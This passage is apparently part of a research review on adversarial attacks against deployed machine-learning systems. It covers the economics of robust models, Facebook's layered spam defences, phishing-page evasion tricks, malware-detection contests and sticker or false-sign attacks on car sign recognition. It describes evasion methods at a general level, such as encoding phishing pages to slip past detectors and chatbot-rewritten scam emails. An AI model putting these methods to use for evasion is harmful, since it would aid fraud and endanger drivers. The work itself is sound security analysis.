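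These may be close to the latest scores, since the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, as Bunzel points out. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), Habibi, Ziu and colleagues reached 76.63% on CIFAR-10 without attacking the model during training, using a network whose units behave like coupled oscillators. The network is less accurate on ordinary pictures than the large adversarially trained models. Because it starts from a random state, they had to use a different version of the standard test, so its score is not directly comparable with the others. Unusual designs have also scored lower when tested more thoroughly. One on RobustBench fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers added alterations made against the model it was based on.

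Some of the remaining failures come from flaws in the test. In a small study with human volunteers, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that about 10% of the altered CIFAR-10 pictures no longer matched their labels, such as a horse that no longer looked like one. Their forecast for models also levels off near 90%, so the highest achievable score on the benchmark is probably well below 100%.

How much accuracy an owner gives up for robustness depends on which undefended model is used for comparison. On RobustBench, the leading CIFAR-10 model is only 1.1 points behind the ordinary model, but the ordinary model is a smaller network trained without the 300 million extra pictures. Bunzel also compared robust models with undefended ones of the same architecture. Where exact matches existed, the average gap was 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. Differences in training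 methods account for part of these gaps, because Bunzel took the undefended scores from published sources and didn't retrain the models. Bunzel argues that a business might accept a loss of two points as insurance but find a loss of ten unacceptable, yet papers on robust models rarely report such a comparison.

### The largest loss worth accepting

Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, a conference paper of 2025, provide a way to decide what loss is acceptable. An ordinary model has accuracy $A$, and a robust one is less accurate by $z$. Attackers send a share $p$ of the inputs, the quantity written as $\pi$ in the owner's formula earlier. An ordinary error costs $c_n$ and an error caused by an attacker costs $c_a$. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that attackers fool the robust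 model only as often as it gets ordinary inputs wrong. Leaving training costs aside, the two models are equally expensive when

$$c_n(1-p)(1-A)+c_a\,p \;=\; c_n(1-p)(1-A+z)+c_a\,p\,(1-A+z)$$

The ordinary model is on the left and the robust one on the right. Subtracting $c_n(1-p)(1-A)$ and $c_a\,p\,(1-A)$ from both sides leaves

$$c_a\,p\,A \;=\; z\,\big[c_n(1-p)+c_a\,p\big]$$

The left side is now what the robust model saves on attacks, and the right side is what its lower accuracy costs. The largest acceptable loss is therefore

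$$z^{*}=\frac{c_a\,p\,A}{c_n(1-p)+c_a\,p}$$

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, this reduces to $z^{*}=pA$. With an accuracy of 95% and attackers submitting 1% of inputs, the owner should give up at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, so a robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate.

If an adversarial error does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the acceptable loss rises to about 48 points. It is this large because attacks on the ordinary model would do as much harm, on average, as an ordinary error on every input. If attacks then fall from 1% to 0.01% of inputs, the acceptable loss drops to about 0.94 points, almost exactly its original value.

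Raff and colleagues accept that costs can differ this much. A borrower who gets a loan by mistake may repay it, or a court may make them, but a fraudster will have moved the money abroad. They still advise most companies against building a robust model, because they think attacks are too rare.

Training costs strengthen their case. All the terms above are costs per input, so the extra training bill has to be divided by the number of inputs the model handles before its next retraining. With $D$ for the result, the condition becomes

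$$c_n(1-p)(1-A)+c_a\,p \;=\; D+(1-A+z)\big[c_n(1-p)+c_a\,p\big]$$

and the largest acceptable loss is

$$z^{*}=\frac{c_a\,p\,A-D}{c_n(1-p)+c_a\,p}$$

The paper prints the last plus sign in the condition as a minus, which would count successful attacks on the robust model as savings. Its result for equal costs, $c_n = D/(pA-z)$, follows from the version with the plus sign.

Suppose that ordinary training costs $100,000, robust training costs nine times as much, and any error costs $1. The extra $800,000 comes to 0.8 cents per input over 100 million inputs, which lowers the acceptable accuracy loss at $p=1\%$ from 0.95 points to 0.15. Over a billion inputs, the acceptable loss would be 0.87 points. A model that handles fewer than about 84 million inputs would not recover the extra training cost even if it lost no accuracy.

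Raff and colleagues estimate that robust training takes 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training, far above the range that Wang and colleagues cite. At 100 times, the model in this example would need more than a billion inputs to break even. Wang and colleagues' range seems more realistic if the network and data stay the same, but an owner who wanted a record score would also need a larger network and more images.

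### Real models against the break-even point

Real robust models are less secure than Raff and colleagues assume. The leading CIFAR-10 model still gets about 26% of attacked pictures wrong. With the measured robust accuracy, $R$, in place of their assumption, and with training costs left out, the break-even condition is

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{c_n\,z}{c_a\,R}$$

The next table applies this to the gaps between the leading robust models and the best undefended ones. It shows what share of inputs would have to come from attackers before the robust model became the better choice.

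| Pictures | Both errors cost the same | An adversarial error costs 100 times more |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 7.3% | 0.08% |
| CIFAR-100 | 33% | 0.49% |
| ImageNet | 9.1% | 0.10% |

The CIFAR-10 figure of 7.3% is close to the 7.1% in the older comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduced. Few owners face attacks on as many as one input in fourteen, so when all errors are about equally harmful, the robust models are clearly the worse choice. When attacks are 100 times as harmful, one attack in about 1,300 inputs is enough to justify the CIFAR-10 model, and a payment system might well see attacks that often. CIFAR-10 is a research benchmark, and the gap on an owner's own task could be smaller or larger. The much worse result for CIFAR-100 suggests that the gap grows when a model has to make finer distinctions.

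### Which attacks Raff and colleagues take seriously

Raff and colleagues sorted attacks by type and by what the attacker knows, to judge where $p$ and $c_a$ might be high enough. A grey-box attacker knows some details of the model. Inversion here covers both copying a model and extracting its training data.

| Attack | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Unrealistic | Unrealistic | Impractical |
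| Inversion and model stealing | Solvable | Solvable | Impractical |
| Evasion | Realistic | Realistic | Impractical |

"Unrealistic" attacks are unlikely unless the owner has been negligent. "Impractical" attacks require so much information that an attacker would do better to try something else. For example, someone with enough access to alter a hospital scan undetected could more easily change the patient's record. "Solvable" attacks have a good remedy that doesn't change the model. Raff and colleagues recommend differential privacy against the extraction of private data, which adds random noise so that the answers reveal little about any one person. They regard a robust model as an important defence against "realistic" attacks.

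The ratings are Raff and colleagues' own judgement of an average company's position. The survey by Grosse and colleagues supports them on evasion, since far more respondents' systems were open to black-box than to white-box evasion. The poisoning rating is harder to accept. Raff and colleagues set the probability of poisoning near zero in all three columns, yet their paper opens with the Tay chatbot. They left Tay out of their case studies because people had poisoned it by hand, but that distinction matters to researchers and hardly to a company that has to apologise for its chatbot.

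Raff and colleagues' case studies also qualify the "impractical" column. Across eight incidents and published attacks, they found robust models most useful where thieves had already obtained the model or its data, or where the owner had to give the model to customers who could take it apart. Both situations lead to white-box attacks. For instance, the antivirus company Cylance sold its detector to home users. Someone outside the company used the product to work out which pieces of text marked a file as harmless, then added them to malicious files, which the detector accepted as safe. Raff and colleagues considered robust machine learning one of the few workable remedies.

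Beyond such cases, they recommend making robustness a priority for governments, whose opponents include other states, for banks, and for successful companies whose models go into other firms' software. They also set out a procedure for managers in these organisations. Other owners can often reduce $p$ with fewer drawbacks by asking for a credit card at sign-up, adding hand-written rules, or retraining every quarter so that an attack stops working soon after someone develops it. These measures put some burden on users or staff, but most don't affect the model's accuracy.

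### Attackers who come later, and losses that come once

The share $p$ can change, just as $\pi$ could in the owner's formula. Fraudsters who discover that an undefended model lets them through will come back and tell others. At a cost ratio of 100, a rise in attacks from 0.01% to 1% of inputs raises the acceptable loss from 0.94 points to 48, so an owner who rejected a robust model on last year's figures could be badly wrong within months. Raff and colleagues concede that the risk can grow. They expect attacks on the model to become the easiest way in as companies improve their ordinary security, and they advise companies to include robustness in their long-term plans.

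An owner could instead wait and watch for attacks, but this requires good measurements. Raff and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of the model's decisions by hand, which gives an upper limit on $p$. If 300 random checks turn up no attack, the owner can be 95% confident only that $p$ is below about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.01% takes about 30,000 checks by people who can recognise an attack. Retraining also takes time, and the losses continue until the new model is ready.

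The assumption that every attack on an ordinary model succeeds, by contrast, favours the robust model. It is accurate for the white-box attacks on RobustBench, but in an earlier experiment that Raff took part in, attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time. At that success rate, the acceptable loss at $p=1\%$ falls from 0.95 points to 0.28 with equal costs, and from 48 points to 14 at a cost ratio of 100. A limit of 14 points would still justify a typical robust CIFAR-10 or ImageNet model, so the result does not depend on this assumption for owners to whom attacks are very costly.

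Another problem is that the formula uses averages, so a hundred frauds of $10,000 have the same effect on it as a single fraud of $1 million. A large bank can treat them alike, but a small lender might survive the hundred smaller frauds, spread over several years, and go bankrupt after the large one. That lender would be sensible to pay more than the expected loss to avoid bankruptcy, as people do when they buy insurance. The formula could allow for this with a higher $c_a$, if the owner had any basis for choosing the number.

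Adversarial training can be the wrong defence even when $c_a$ is high. In one case that Raff and colleagues describe, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past the face recognition of a government tax system in China, and obtained $77 million with fraudulent invoices. Adversarial training against tiny changes in colour would probably not have stopped them, because they showed the system a convincing picture of somebody else's face. Raff and colleagues suggest fingerprints, or registration in person with a cryptographic key.

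## Spam at Facebook and phishing pages at a security company

The fraudsters in the Chinese tax case fooled a face-recognition model with pictures of other people's faces and did not need to compute the model's gradients. Two industry cases that Apruzzese and colleagues published in 2022 suggest that this is normal. One describes how Facebook stopped spam, and the other describes how phishers tried to get past a security company's detector.

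### Four layers at Facebook

Suppose a spammer wants to post a pornographic picture with a link on Facebook. Research papers usually assume that a single classifier examines the picture and blocks or allows it, and that the spammer sees the decision immediately. The spammer could then submit hundreds of slightly different versions and use the decisions to find one that passes.

At Facebook in 2022, a post had to get through four layers of defence, and the classifiers that examined content were in the last. The first, the automation layer, checked whether a program was carrying out an action, such as reading or posting, and it stopped anyone who sent many test posts in a short time. Next, the access layer checked whether the poster had obtained permission legitimately. Posting requires an account, and most abuse came from fake or hijacked accounts.

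The activity layer checked behaviour, such as how an account interacted with other users and how fast it acted. Professional spammers find it hard to pass for ordinary users because they have to post a great deal. Hardly anyone buys the fake Ray-Bans, so each post earns very little. A spammer who posted rarely and imitated a normal user would be harder to catch, but would do a lot of work for little money. Apruzzese and colleagues expect few spammers to try this and think it is acceptable for the activity layer to miss them.

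The application layer examined the content itself. It dealt with nudity, hate speech and gun sales, which the other layers would let through because genuine users also post them. The deep-learning models that researchers like to attack were most useful in this layer.

A spammer who wanted to probe the content classifier had to get every test post past the other three layers. If Facebook blocked a post, the spammer usually could not tell which layer was responsible, so did not know whether to change the picture, post more slowly or find another account. The layers also shared information, so Facebook could allow fewer posts from an account that looked suspicious but not suspicious enough to block. A separate response layer then chose between banning the user, removing the post, showing a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to tell people from programs) and waiting. The same picture could get different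 results at different times.

This undermines the usual black-box attack, which compares the answers to nearly identical inputs to work out which change helps. If the second answer differs because Facebook has begun to distrust the account, the attacker draws a false conclusion about the picture. The attacker would also need many accounts. Most of the black-box attacks that Grosse and colleagues compared needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. If each account survived five test posts, a 500-query attack would use up 100 accounts. A spammer could instead train a substitute model at home, perfect the picture on that and post it once. The layers do not prevent this, but they still limit how widely one person can spread the result.

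The arrangement also suited Facebook as the system's owner. A CAPTCHA delays an innocent user by a few seconds, while a wrongful ban may lose that user for good. Facebook could therefore use CAPTCHAs on weaker suspicion, because each false positive did less harm. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked for Facebook's parent company, do not report how much spam each layer caught, how many harmless posts it blocked or what it cost to run. Their account therefore shows that the standard laboratory attack did not fit Facebook, but not how well the defence worked.

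### One hundred phishing pages

A phishing page imitates the website of a bank or another company to collect passwords. To find out whether phishers used adversarial examples, Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and a search for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. They then asked an unnamed leading security company about its commercial phishing detector.

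The detector combined several image classifiers, each with its own task, such as identifying logos or finding login forms. It scored each page, blocked or allowed most pages automatically, and sent the uncertain ones to analysts. Phishers could not easily test a page against it, because they would have had to subscribe to the product, open the page and wait to see whether it appeared on a blocklist.

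Apruzzese and colleagues looked at the 40 websites that phishers imitated most in July 2022. That month the security company's phishing detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the researchers checked the screenshots for possible adversarial examples and stopped once they had found 100, after inspecting about 4,600 pages. The detector had marked the rest of these pages as uncertain because they looked unlike anything in its training data, for example after a company had changed its logo.

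The table shows what they found on the 100 pages. The counts add up to 147 because some pages used several tricks.

| Trick | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several forms or images, overlaid or in a grid | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
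| Disguised login words, such as "Passwrd" | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

Most of these tricks stop software from reading the company's name or recognising its logo. Phishers have used such methods against text-recognition software for decades, and the methods require no knowledge of the model. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that it makes sense for a phisher to choose them over anything that takes more computation.

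They also concede that they cannot prove how anyone made a page. A phisher may have blurred a logo by guesswork or with an algorithm, and the only way to be certain would be to ask. They mention two research projects on tracing attacks on models and call for more work on such forensics.

The lack of evidence is also partly due to which pages they examined. Pages with confident scores did not go to the analysts, so an adversarial example that made the detector confidently score a phishing page as harmless would not have reached them. The two reviewers also judged the pages by eye, so they could easily have missed changes designed to be invisible. The study is therefore good evidence that simple tricks were common among pages the detector could not score confidently, but weaker evidence that adversarial examples were rare. Apruzzese and colleagues have released the screenshots, so others can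 check their judgement.

A larger study found a similar pattern, though it tested published research models instead of a company's detector. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2024) collected 451,000 real phishing pages from 2021 to 2023 and inspected 6,000 that the models had missed. Of the 1,000 they inspected for Phishpedia, a model that recognises logos, 74% differed visibly from its reference examples. In 19% of cases the logo was out of date, possibly because the phisher was careless. Another 16% had a changed background behind the logo, and 9% had no logo.

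The remaining 26% had logos that looked much like the real ones. Ji and colleagues analysed 206 of these, and 190 scored between 0.6 and the match threshold of 0.83. They call these scores just below the threshold and say they could indicate adversarial manipulation. This is weak evidence, because any logo the model fails to match scores below the threshold by definition.

Ji and colleagues also tried the attacks themselves. Phishpedia caught 68% of test pages that showed a genuine logo at a false web address. It caught 58% when they altered the logos with the repeated gradient steps used in adversarial training, 18% with recoloured logos, and 11% with the logo removed. A page without a logo may fool fewer victims, but on these figures a phisher would have had little reason to use gradients.

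The same tests show why an owner might tolerate so many misses. Phishpedia caught 57% of a smaller sample of phishing pages but wrongly flagged 16% of 2,500 harmless ones. PhishIntention, a related model with additional checks, caught only 49% but flagged none of the harmless pages. A browser maker that had to avoid blocking real banks would probably choose PhishIntention despite its misses.

### What 320 queries cost

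Apruzzese and colleagues used a contest that ran from 6 August to 17 September 2021 to show why the number of queries is a poor measure of the effort an attack takes. The security company CUJO AI supplied seven detectors and gave entrants ten phishing pages. Under the rules in its *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021), entrants had to rewrite each page's code so that the detectors rated it less than 10% likely to be phishing, while the page looked exactly the same in a browser. They earned a point for each detector that a page evaded, and ties went to the entrant who had made fewer queries. Four of the nine entrants reached the maximum of 70 points.

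| Place | Queries | First submission | Last submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (Kaspersky, two people) | 320 | Day 31 | Day 42 |
| Second | 343 | Day 31 | Day 41 |
| Third (Ryan Reeves, alone) | 608 | Day 5 | Day 12 |
| Fourth | 9,982 | Day 17 | Day 42 |

The winning attack used about half as many queries as Reeves's. But two people over 42 days comes to 84 person-days, seven times his 12 (the paper prints eight). Nobody recorded the hours worked, so 84 is an upper limit. Even if the Kaspersky team did nothing before day 31, its two members could have spent about 22 person-days by the end, still more than Reeves.

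Reeves went down a list of popular websites until he found one, Adobe's home page, that all seven detectors accepted. He hid the phishing page in the home page's code as a long string of letters and digits, with a short program that rebuilt the phishing page when somebody opened the file. The winners, who worked on phishing detection at the security company Kaspersky, hid their pages similarly but mixed Bible verses into the string so that the characters looked more like ordinary text. They wrote that they had used no adversarial machine-learning techniques "per se" and had relied on tricks they knew from real phishing pages.

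The scoring rule affected how Kaspersky's team worked. They first considered model stealing, so that they could practise on copies of the detectors, but they say they gave this up when they saw that the leader had a perfect score with 343 queries. Apruzzese and colleagues doubt this, because that score appeared only on day 41, ten days after Kaspersky's first submission. They agree, however, that the public ranking pushed entrants to save queries even if that took more time. The fourth-placed entrant apparently saved time rather than queries by leaving most of the work to a program.

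Query counts are also a poor guide to skill. CUJO AI's own testers needed about 5,000 queries even though they knew something about the system, and the entrant in last place made 110,222 queries and scored three points. The resources needed to make queries also depend on the owner's system. Sending 10,000 automated queries took almost no resources on the contest's interface, but would have required a large supply of accounts at Facebook. An owner therefore learns little about who could carry out an attack from a paper that reports only the number of queries.

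Kaspersky also entered that year's malware contest, and this time its team tried gradients. Kaspersky says the team trained its own neural network on public data and altered malicious files until the network classified them as harmless. The altered files also got past other models the team had trained, but five of the six detectors in the contest still caught them. The team did better by making malicious files resemble a harmless Windows file, although some of the altered files then failed the contest's check that they still worked. Similarly, the winning attackers in the 2020 contest hid malware inside another program and got every sample past every detector. One of those detectors had won the defence prize for stopping 77% of all the malware entrants submitted.

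The detector that won the 2021 defence prize would have been useless to a system owner because it flagged most of the clean files that Kaspersky's team gave it, including ordinary programs such as Notepad and Paint. The contest limited false positives but measured them on a hidden collection of files that the team thought too narrow.

### The exchange with Sophos

In July 2022, Joshua Saxe, chief scientist of the AI team at Sophos, explained on Twitter why adversarial examples were not its main concern. He posted a diagram contrasting the simple malware detector in research papers with the many stages of a real one. Battista Biggio, a leading researcher on attacks against models, largely agreed, but thought that systematically searching for changes that fool a detector could still reveal blind spots in a complex system.

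Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at Sophos, replied with the economic argument described earlier, that other attacks already got through more often and the optimisation was not the expensive part of this one. He bet that if criminals used most published attacks on a large scale, Sophos would block the attacks within hours and the criminals would have to rewrite the tool that produced the files. Files from the same tool tend to share recognisable features, and changes that fool a model may leave these in place. An analyst who finds one of these features can write a rule that blocks all the files at once.

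Biggio answered that he and his colleagues had wanted to show that some designs, such as models that learn directly from a file's raw bytes, were much less secure than others. He said they had never set out to beat a complete antivirus product. Apruzzese and colleagues think both men made a valid point but were talking about different attackers. Berlin meant criminals who send out large numbers of files, while researchers tend to imagine a subtler attacker in their papers.

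Berlin's argument is weaker against this subtler attacker, because a file made for one victim may never reach an analyst. The security company may also lose little from such an attack. Apruzzese and colleagues give the example of a customer who pays a ransom after malware gets past a detector. In most cases the contract protects the security company, so the customer bears the loss. A company that ranks threats by its own losses could therefore reasonably rank targeted attacks lower than its customers would.

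Companies put their effort into defences that owed little to research on gradients. Facebook built layers of defence, many of them ordinary security measures. The phishing detector's owner had analysts look at doubtful pages and used their decisions to improve the system. Kaspersky's team noted that real products do not rely on a page's code alone. Anderson (2021), in *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, drew a similar lesson from test attacks on Microsoft's own systems, and named access control and permissions as the most important safeguard for machine learning. Anderson also co-wrote the Facebook and phishing cases, so this support is not fully independent. These accounts describe companies with more pressing problems, and none mentions a company that tried a robust model and rejected it.

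### Evasion in 2025 and 2026

More recent studies of phishing have found that many attackers hide from the detector altogether. *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild* (Ousat, Tofighi and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,300 phishing kits from 2020 to 2023. Criminals use these ready-made packages to set up fake websites. About 46% of the kits blocked visitors from listed internet addresses, such as those of security companies and search engines, and some blocked any visitor whose network had "University" in its name. Almost 10% used nearly the same list of addresses, and 22% had no means of evasion. Ousat and colleagues acknowledge that they may have failed to collect more sophisticated kits.

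Such blocking still works. In a two-week pilot of a new scanner, *TraceScope* (2026) found that 18 of 71 live web addresses blocked the older crawlers used for comparison. *PhishLumos* (2025) reports that automated scanners often failed to retrieve the content of addresses that human analysts had confirmed as phishing. Even a robust classifier cannot classify a page it never receives, so for these attacks an owner would gain more from a crawler that passes for an ordinary visitor than from a more robust classifier.

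AI has made disguises easier to produce. Microsoft's *AI vs AI* (2025) describes a campaign from August 2025 in which an email attachment hid its malicious code among business terms such as "revenue" and "shares". Microsoft thought a language model had probably written the disguise, partly because its own AI tool rated the code as too wordy for a person to have written. Microsoft's filter still blocked the campaign, because the disguise left other warning signs unchanged. The emails had the same sender and recipient address, the attachment posed as a PDF, and the link led to a domain already associated with phishing. This example is limited to an attack Microsoft caught, since it could not report one it missed.

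Security companies disagree about how long such clues will last, and one seems undecided. The Hacker News' *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (2026) reports a warning from the email-security company Proofpoint, which was promoting its own method of detecting a message's intent. Less than two months later, Proofpoint's *2026: The Year of AI Slop* (2026) said AI-assisted email attacks were in reality "much sloppier" than the hype. Both may be true if only a few criminals use AI carefully.

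Criminals can also now buy tools that provide some of the persistence researchers attribute to attackers. In *New PhaaS Platform Uses AI to Craft Phishing Lures and Mask Malicious Activity*, Maundrill (2026) reports on Athena StealthRoute, a phishing service with a built-in AI studio. In *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams*, Udinmwen (2026) describes TheMailer, a $6,000 kit that tests scam emails against spam filters and has a chatbot rewrite the blocked ones until they pass. This is the kind of black-box evasion attack researchers study, except that it uses a chatbot's rewording instead of an estimated gradient.

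TheMailer weakens the argument that such attacks take too much effort, because every buyer can now use one criminal's engineering. A limit on queries will not stop buyers who can test messages on a filter they run themselves. But rewording a message does not change which server sends it or where its link leads, so a filter that also checks these can still catch an email whose text has passed.

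## Doctored traffic signs and the cars on sale

In a car on sale, as in an email filter, the model is only one part of the system. Other software operates between the model that reads road signs and the car's response. Researchers who tested only the model overestimated some attacks on cars and underestimated others.

Many new cars have a camera and a model that detects road signs in each frame of video. Depending on the car, the system shows the sign on the dashboard, warns the driver or adjusts the speed. An attacker can try to hide a real sign from the model, usually by putting stickers on it, or make the model detect a false one, for example with a poster that people would not take for a sign. A car that misses a stop sign may drive into crossing traffic, and one that brakes for a false sign may be hit from behind.

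Attackers usually design the sticker or poster using a model of their own. *Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure for a false stop sign. A program pastes the design into a street scene, changes its size, angle and shape at random, and runs the model on the result. It then uses the gradient to alter the design so that the model classifies it as a stop sign with more confidence. After many rounds with different scenes, the design works from a range of distances and angles. The attacker has white-box knowledge of this practice model and hopes the design will also fool the car's model, which the manufacturer keeps secret.

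The threat became widely known in 2017. Morris (2017), in *Researchers Show How Simple Stickers Could Trick Self-Driving Cars*, reported that a team from four American universities had made changes to street signs that looked harmless to people but completely altered how a model classified them. The researchers thought the method would probably not work unchanged on existing self-driving cars. Later reports dropped this caution. CBS News' *Tesla tricked into speeding by researchers using electrical tape*, for instance, said the stickers had fooled a self-driving car, although the team had attacked image classifiers.

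### Thirty combinations, two successes

A team led by Ningfei Wang at the University of California, Irvine, tested published traffic-sign attacks on four commercial car models and presented the results in 2025. The attacks had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations of sign, attack and car tested. The average success rate was 6.67%, compared with 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks.

Since 28 combinations never worked, an average of 6.67% means the other two worked every time. Both successes were against one function of some of the systems. The average is a poor guide to any particular car because an attack tended to work reliably or not at all.

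The university's announcement made the findings sound more alarming. UC Irvine (2025) wrote that stickers could confuse self-driving vehicles and quoted a co-author on the 150,000 rides a week then provided by Waymo, the driverless taxi company. But the team had tested driver-assistance systems in consumer cars, and its attacks mostly failed. The announcement is more useful on what an attacker needs: a computer with a graphics card, free software and a colour printer.

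Four car models cannot represent the whole market, and the published results are not matched to brands, so outsiders cannot check whether a software update has since changed them. The team also used attacks designed for academic models rather than tailoring new ones to these cars. The low success rate is therefore good evidence that published attacks carry over poorly, but weak evidence that the cars would withstand an attacker who bought one and practised on it. Because the tests relied on what the driver-assistance systems displayed, they do not show how a car would have driven.

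### Sign memory

The Irvine team traced part of the gap to a common design they call spatial memorisation. Once the car detects a sign, it stores the detection until it has passed the sign's position. This helps in ordinary driving, when a lorry may block the view or the sign may leave the camera's field of view just before the car reaches it.

A car with sign memory remembers a sign once it has detected it, so the team's new measures of attack success cover the car's whole approach to a sign. A hiding attack succeeds only if the car never detects the sign during the approach, and a false-sign attack succeeds if the car detects the false sign even once.

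In a simplified version, the car gets $n$ separate looks at the sign. At look $i$, an attack hides a real sign with probability $h_i$ or makes a false one appear with probability $a_i$. If the looks are independent, the chances of success over the whole approach are

$$H=h_1h_2\cdots h_n \qquad\text{and}\qquad A=1-(1-a_1)(1-a_2)\cdots(1-a_n)$$

An attack with a 90% chance of hiding the sign at each look has only a $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%, chance of hiding it at all 20 looks. A false sign that the model detects at only 10% of looks still gets into memory 88% of the time. The table gives the results for other rates, also with 20 looks.

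| Success at each look | Hides a real sign throughout | Makes a false sign appear at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Practically never | 64% |
| 10% | Practically never | 88% |
| 50% | About one approach in a million | Practically always |
| 90% | 12% | Practically always |
| 99% | 82% | Practically always |

A hiding attack that scores well in a paper may therefore barely work against a car with sign memory, and a fake sign that scores badly may be a serious threat. By the team's measures, some published success rates fell to 6.6% or less. Wang told the university that memory made signs harder to hide but made faking a stop sign "much easier than we expected".

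Real looks are correlated because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. A sticker that works in one frame will probably work in the next, so a real attack with a 90% rate could do better than 12%. It could also do worse: if the sticker always fails at one particular distance, it will never hide the sign for the whole approach, because every car passes through that distance. A car going twice as fast gets about ten looks instead of 20, so the 90% attack would succeed 35% of the time if the looks were independent.

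Manufacturers can make false signs less effective by requiring several detections before the car reacts. In the simulations for *AdROD* (2026), a proposed defence for the models that detect objects on the road, the car starts to stop only after it has detected a stop sign in at least three frames within a short time, two of them consecutive. If the car had to detect a sign in any three of the 20 looks instead of one, the false sign with a 10% rate would succeed 32% of the time instead of 88%, but the hiding attack with a 90% rate would succeed 68% of the time instead of 12%. A manufacturer who tightens the rule against one attack therefore helps the other, and the rule must also work in rain and low sun when no one is attacking.

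### False signs on two production cars

Some of the Irvine researchers later designed a false sign for this setting. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures that resemble graffiti or advertising, and adjusted them until a freely available model identified them as signs. They then drove two production cars from leading brands past the pictures, ten times for each arrangement. They aimed to make one car display a 5 km/h speed limit and the other a "Children Crossing" sign. After each run, they moved the car away and made sure its memory was clear. The false sign appeared on the car's display in 97% of runs.

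This result suggests that sign memory only partly explains the 28 failures. In the same paper, an older false-sign attack fooled the model it was built on 98.6% of the time but most other models less than 5% of the time. Such an attack would probably fail on a car even if the car had no sign memory. Ma and colleagues' pictures fooled eight different models 82.7% of the time on average, so it is less surprising that they also fooled the cars.

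They also asked 121 people about the pictures. Only 21% thought they contained a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine sign. This matters because a convincing fake sign would also fool human drivers and be plainly illegal. The disguise was imperfect, though, since only 41% thought such a picture was likely to appear in daily life. The test covered two cars and two kinds of sign on one sunny afternoon, and it again measured success by what the car displayed.

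### From the dashboard to the brakes

A driver may barely notice a false speed limit on the dashboard but will certainly notice if the car stops. Tests of whether false signs can make a car stop have given mixed results. In 2020, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues got Tesla's Autopilot to stop in the middle of a road by showing a stop sign for 125 milliseconds in an advertisement on a digital billboard (*Phantom of the ADAS*). They suspect Tesla chose to be "better safe than sorry" and let the car react to things only the camera had detected.

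Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues found the opposite in a simulator. They hid a false stop sign in a picture of a red flower and put it on a pedestrian's T-shirt. The shirt pushed the model towards detecting a stop sign, but the car did not stop in any of ten runs. When two pedestrians each wore half of the picture and walked along with the car, it stopped in up to 50% of runs. Two pedestrians standing still had no effect. With only ten runs, the single shirt's true success rate could still be as high as about 26%, but the false sign clearly had to be large and stay in view.

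Distance made a similar difference in simulations by Ma and colleagues. Their false sign stopped the car in all ten runs, while three older designs never did, which they attribute to detection range. In a road test, a model recognised one of the older designs only from about 15 metres, but the new one from as far as 30 metres. A single detection may therefore be enough to put a sign on the display but not to trigger the brakes.

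Hiding attacks can fail at this stage as well. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that made a model miss objects more than 70% of the time could have no effect once the rest of the driving software was running. It also cites an attack in which patches on the road surface made cars with automatic lane-centring leave their lane before a driver could react. Nobody could have worked out which of these attacks was dangerous from the success rate on the model alone.

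Researchers and manufacturers have been working towards different goals. Researchers who score single images count every wrong label as a success for the attacker. Manufacturers design and answer for the whole drive, so they can tolerate many wrong labels if the car still stops at the line, but not one that causes an emergency stop on a motorway. A defence that makes the model more accurate on attacked images may do little for them. In the simplified example, halving a false sign's success rate at each look from 10% to 5% lowers its overall success rate only from 88% to 64%.

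Some recent papers measure what manufacturers care about. *AdROD* distinguishes between a safe stop, a marginal stop on or slightly beyond the line, and a missed stop. *RACF* (2026), which tests a method of correcting a car's distance estimates, does not count a stop as successful if the car brakes too late, even if it eventually halts. But it starts each attack only after the car has stably detected the stop sign, and a car with sign memory would presumably have stored the sign by then. Other researchers still score the model alone. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026), which uses a rotating infrared display to disrupt sign recognition, reports how often two image classifiers misclassify signs at 5, 10, 15 and 20 metres.

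### Defences that lose real signs

Ma and colleagues tested three defences that look for suspicious patches in the camera image. NutNet was the best at stopping the attack, reducing its success rate to 44%, but the model then detected only 4% of genuine signs. With NAPGuard, the model could still detect 97% of genuine signs, but the attack succeeded 83% of the time. No manufacturer could sell a car with NutNet on these figures, because the defence would make the car miss far more signs than any attacker would.

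Ma and colleagues also tried simple image filters, such as compression and blurring, which are fast enough for a moving car. Most partly reduced the attack at high strength. They reject these filters as impractical because a single failure may have severe consequences. That standard seems too strict for a manufacturer, who might well accept a fast filter that stopped some attacks, provided it did not make the car miss real signs.

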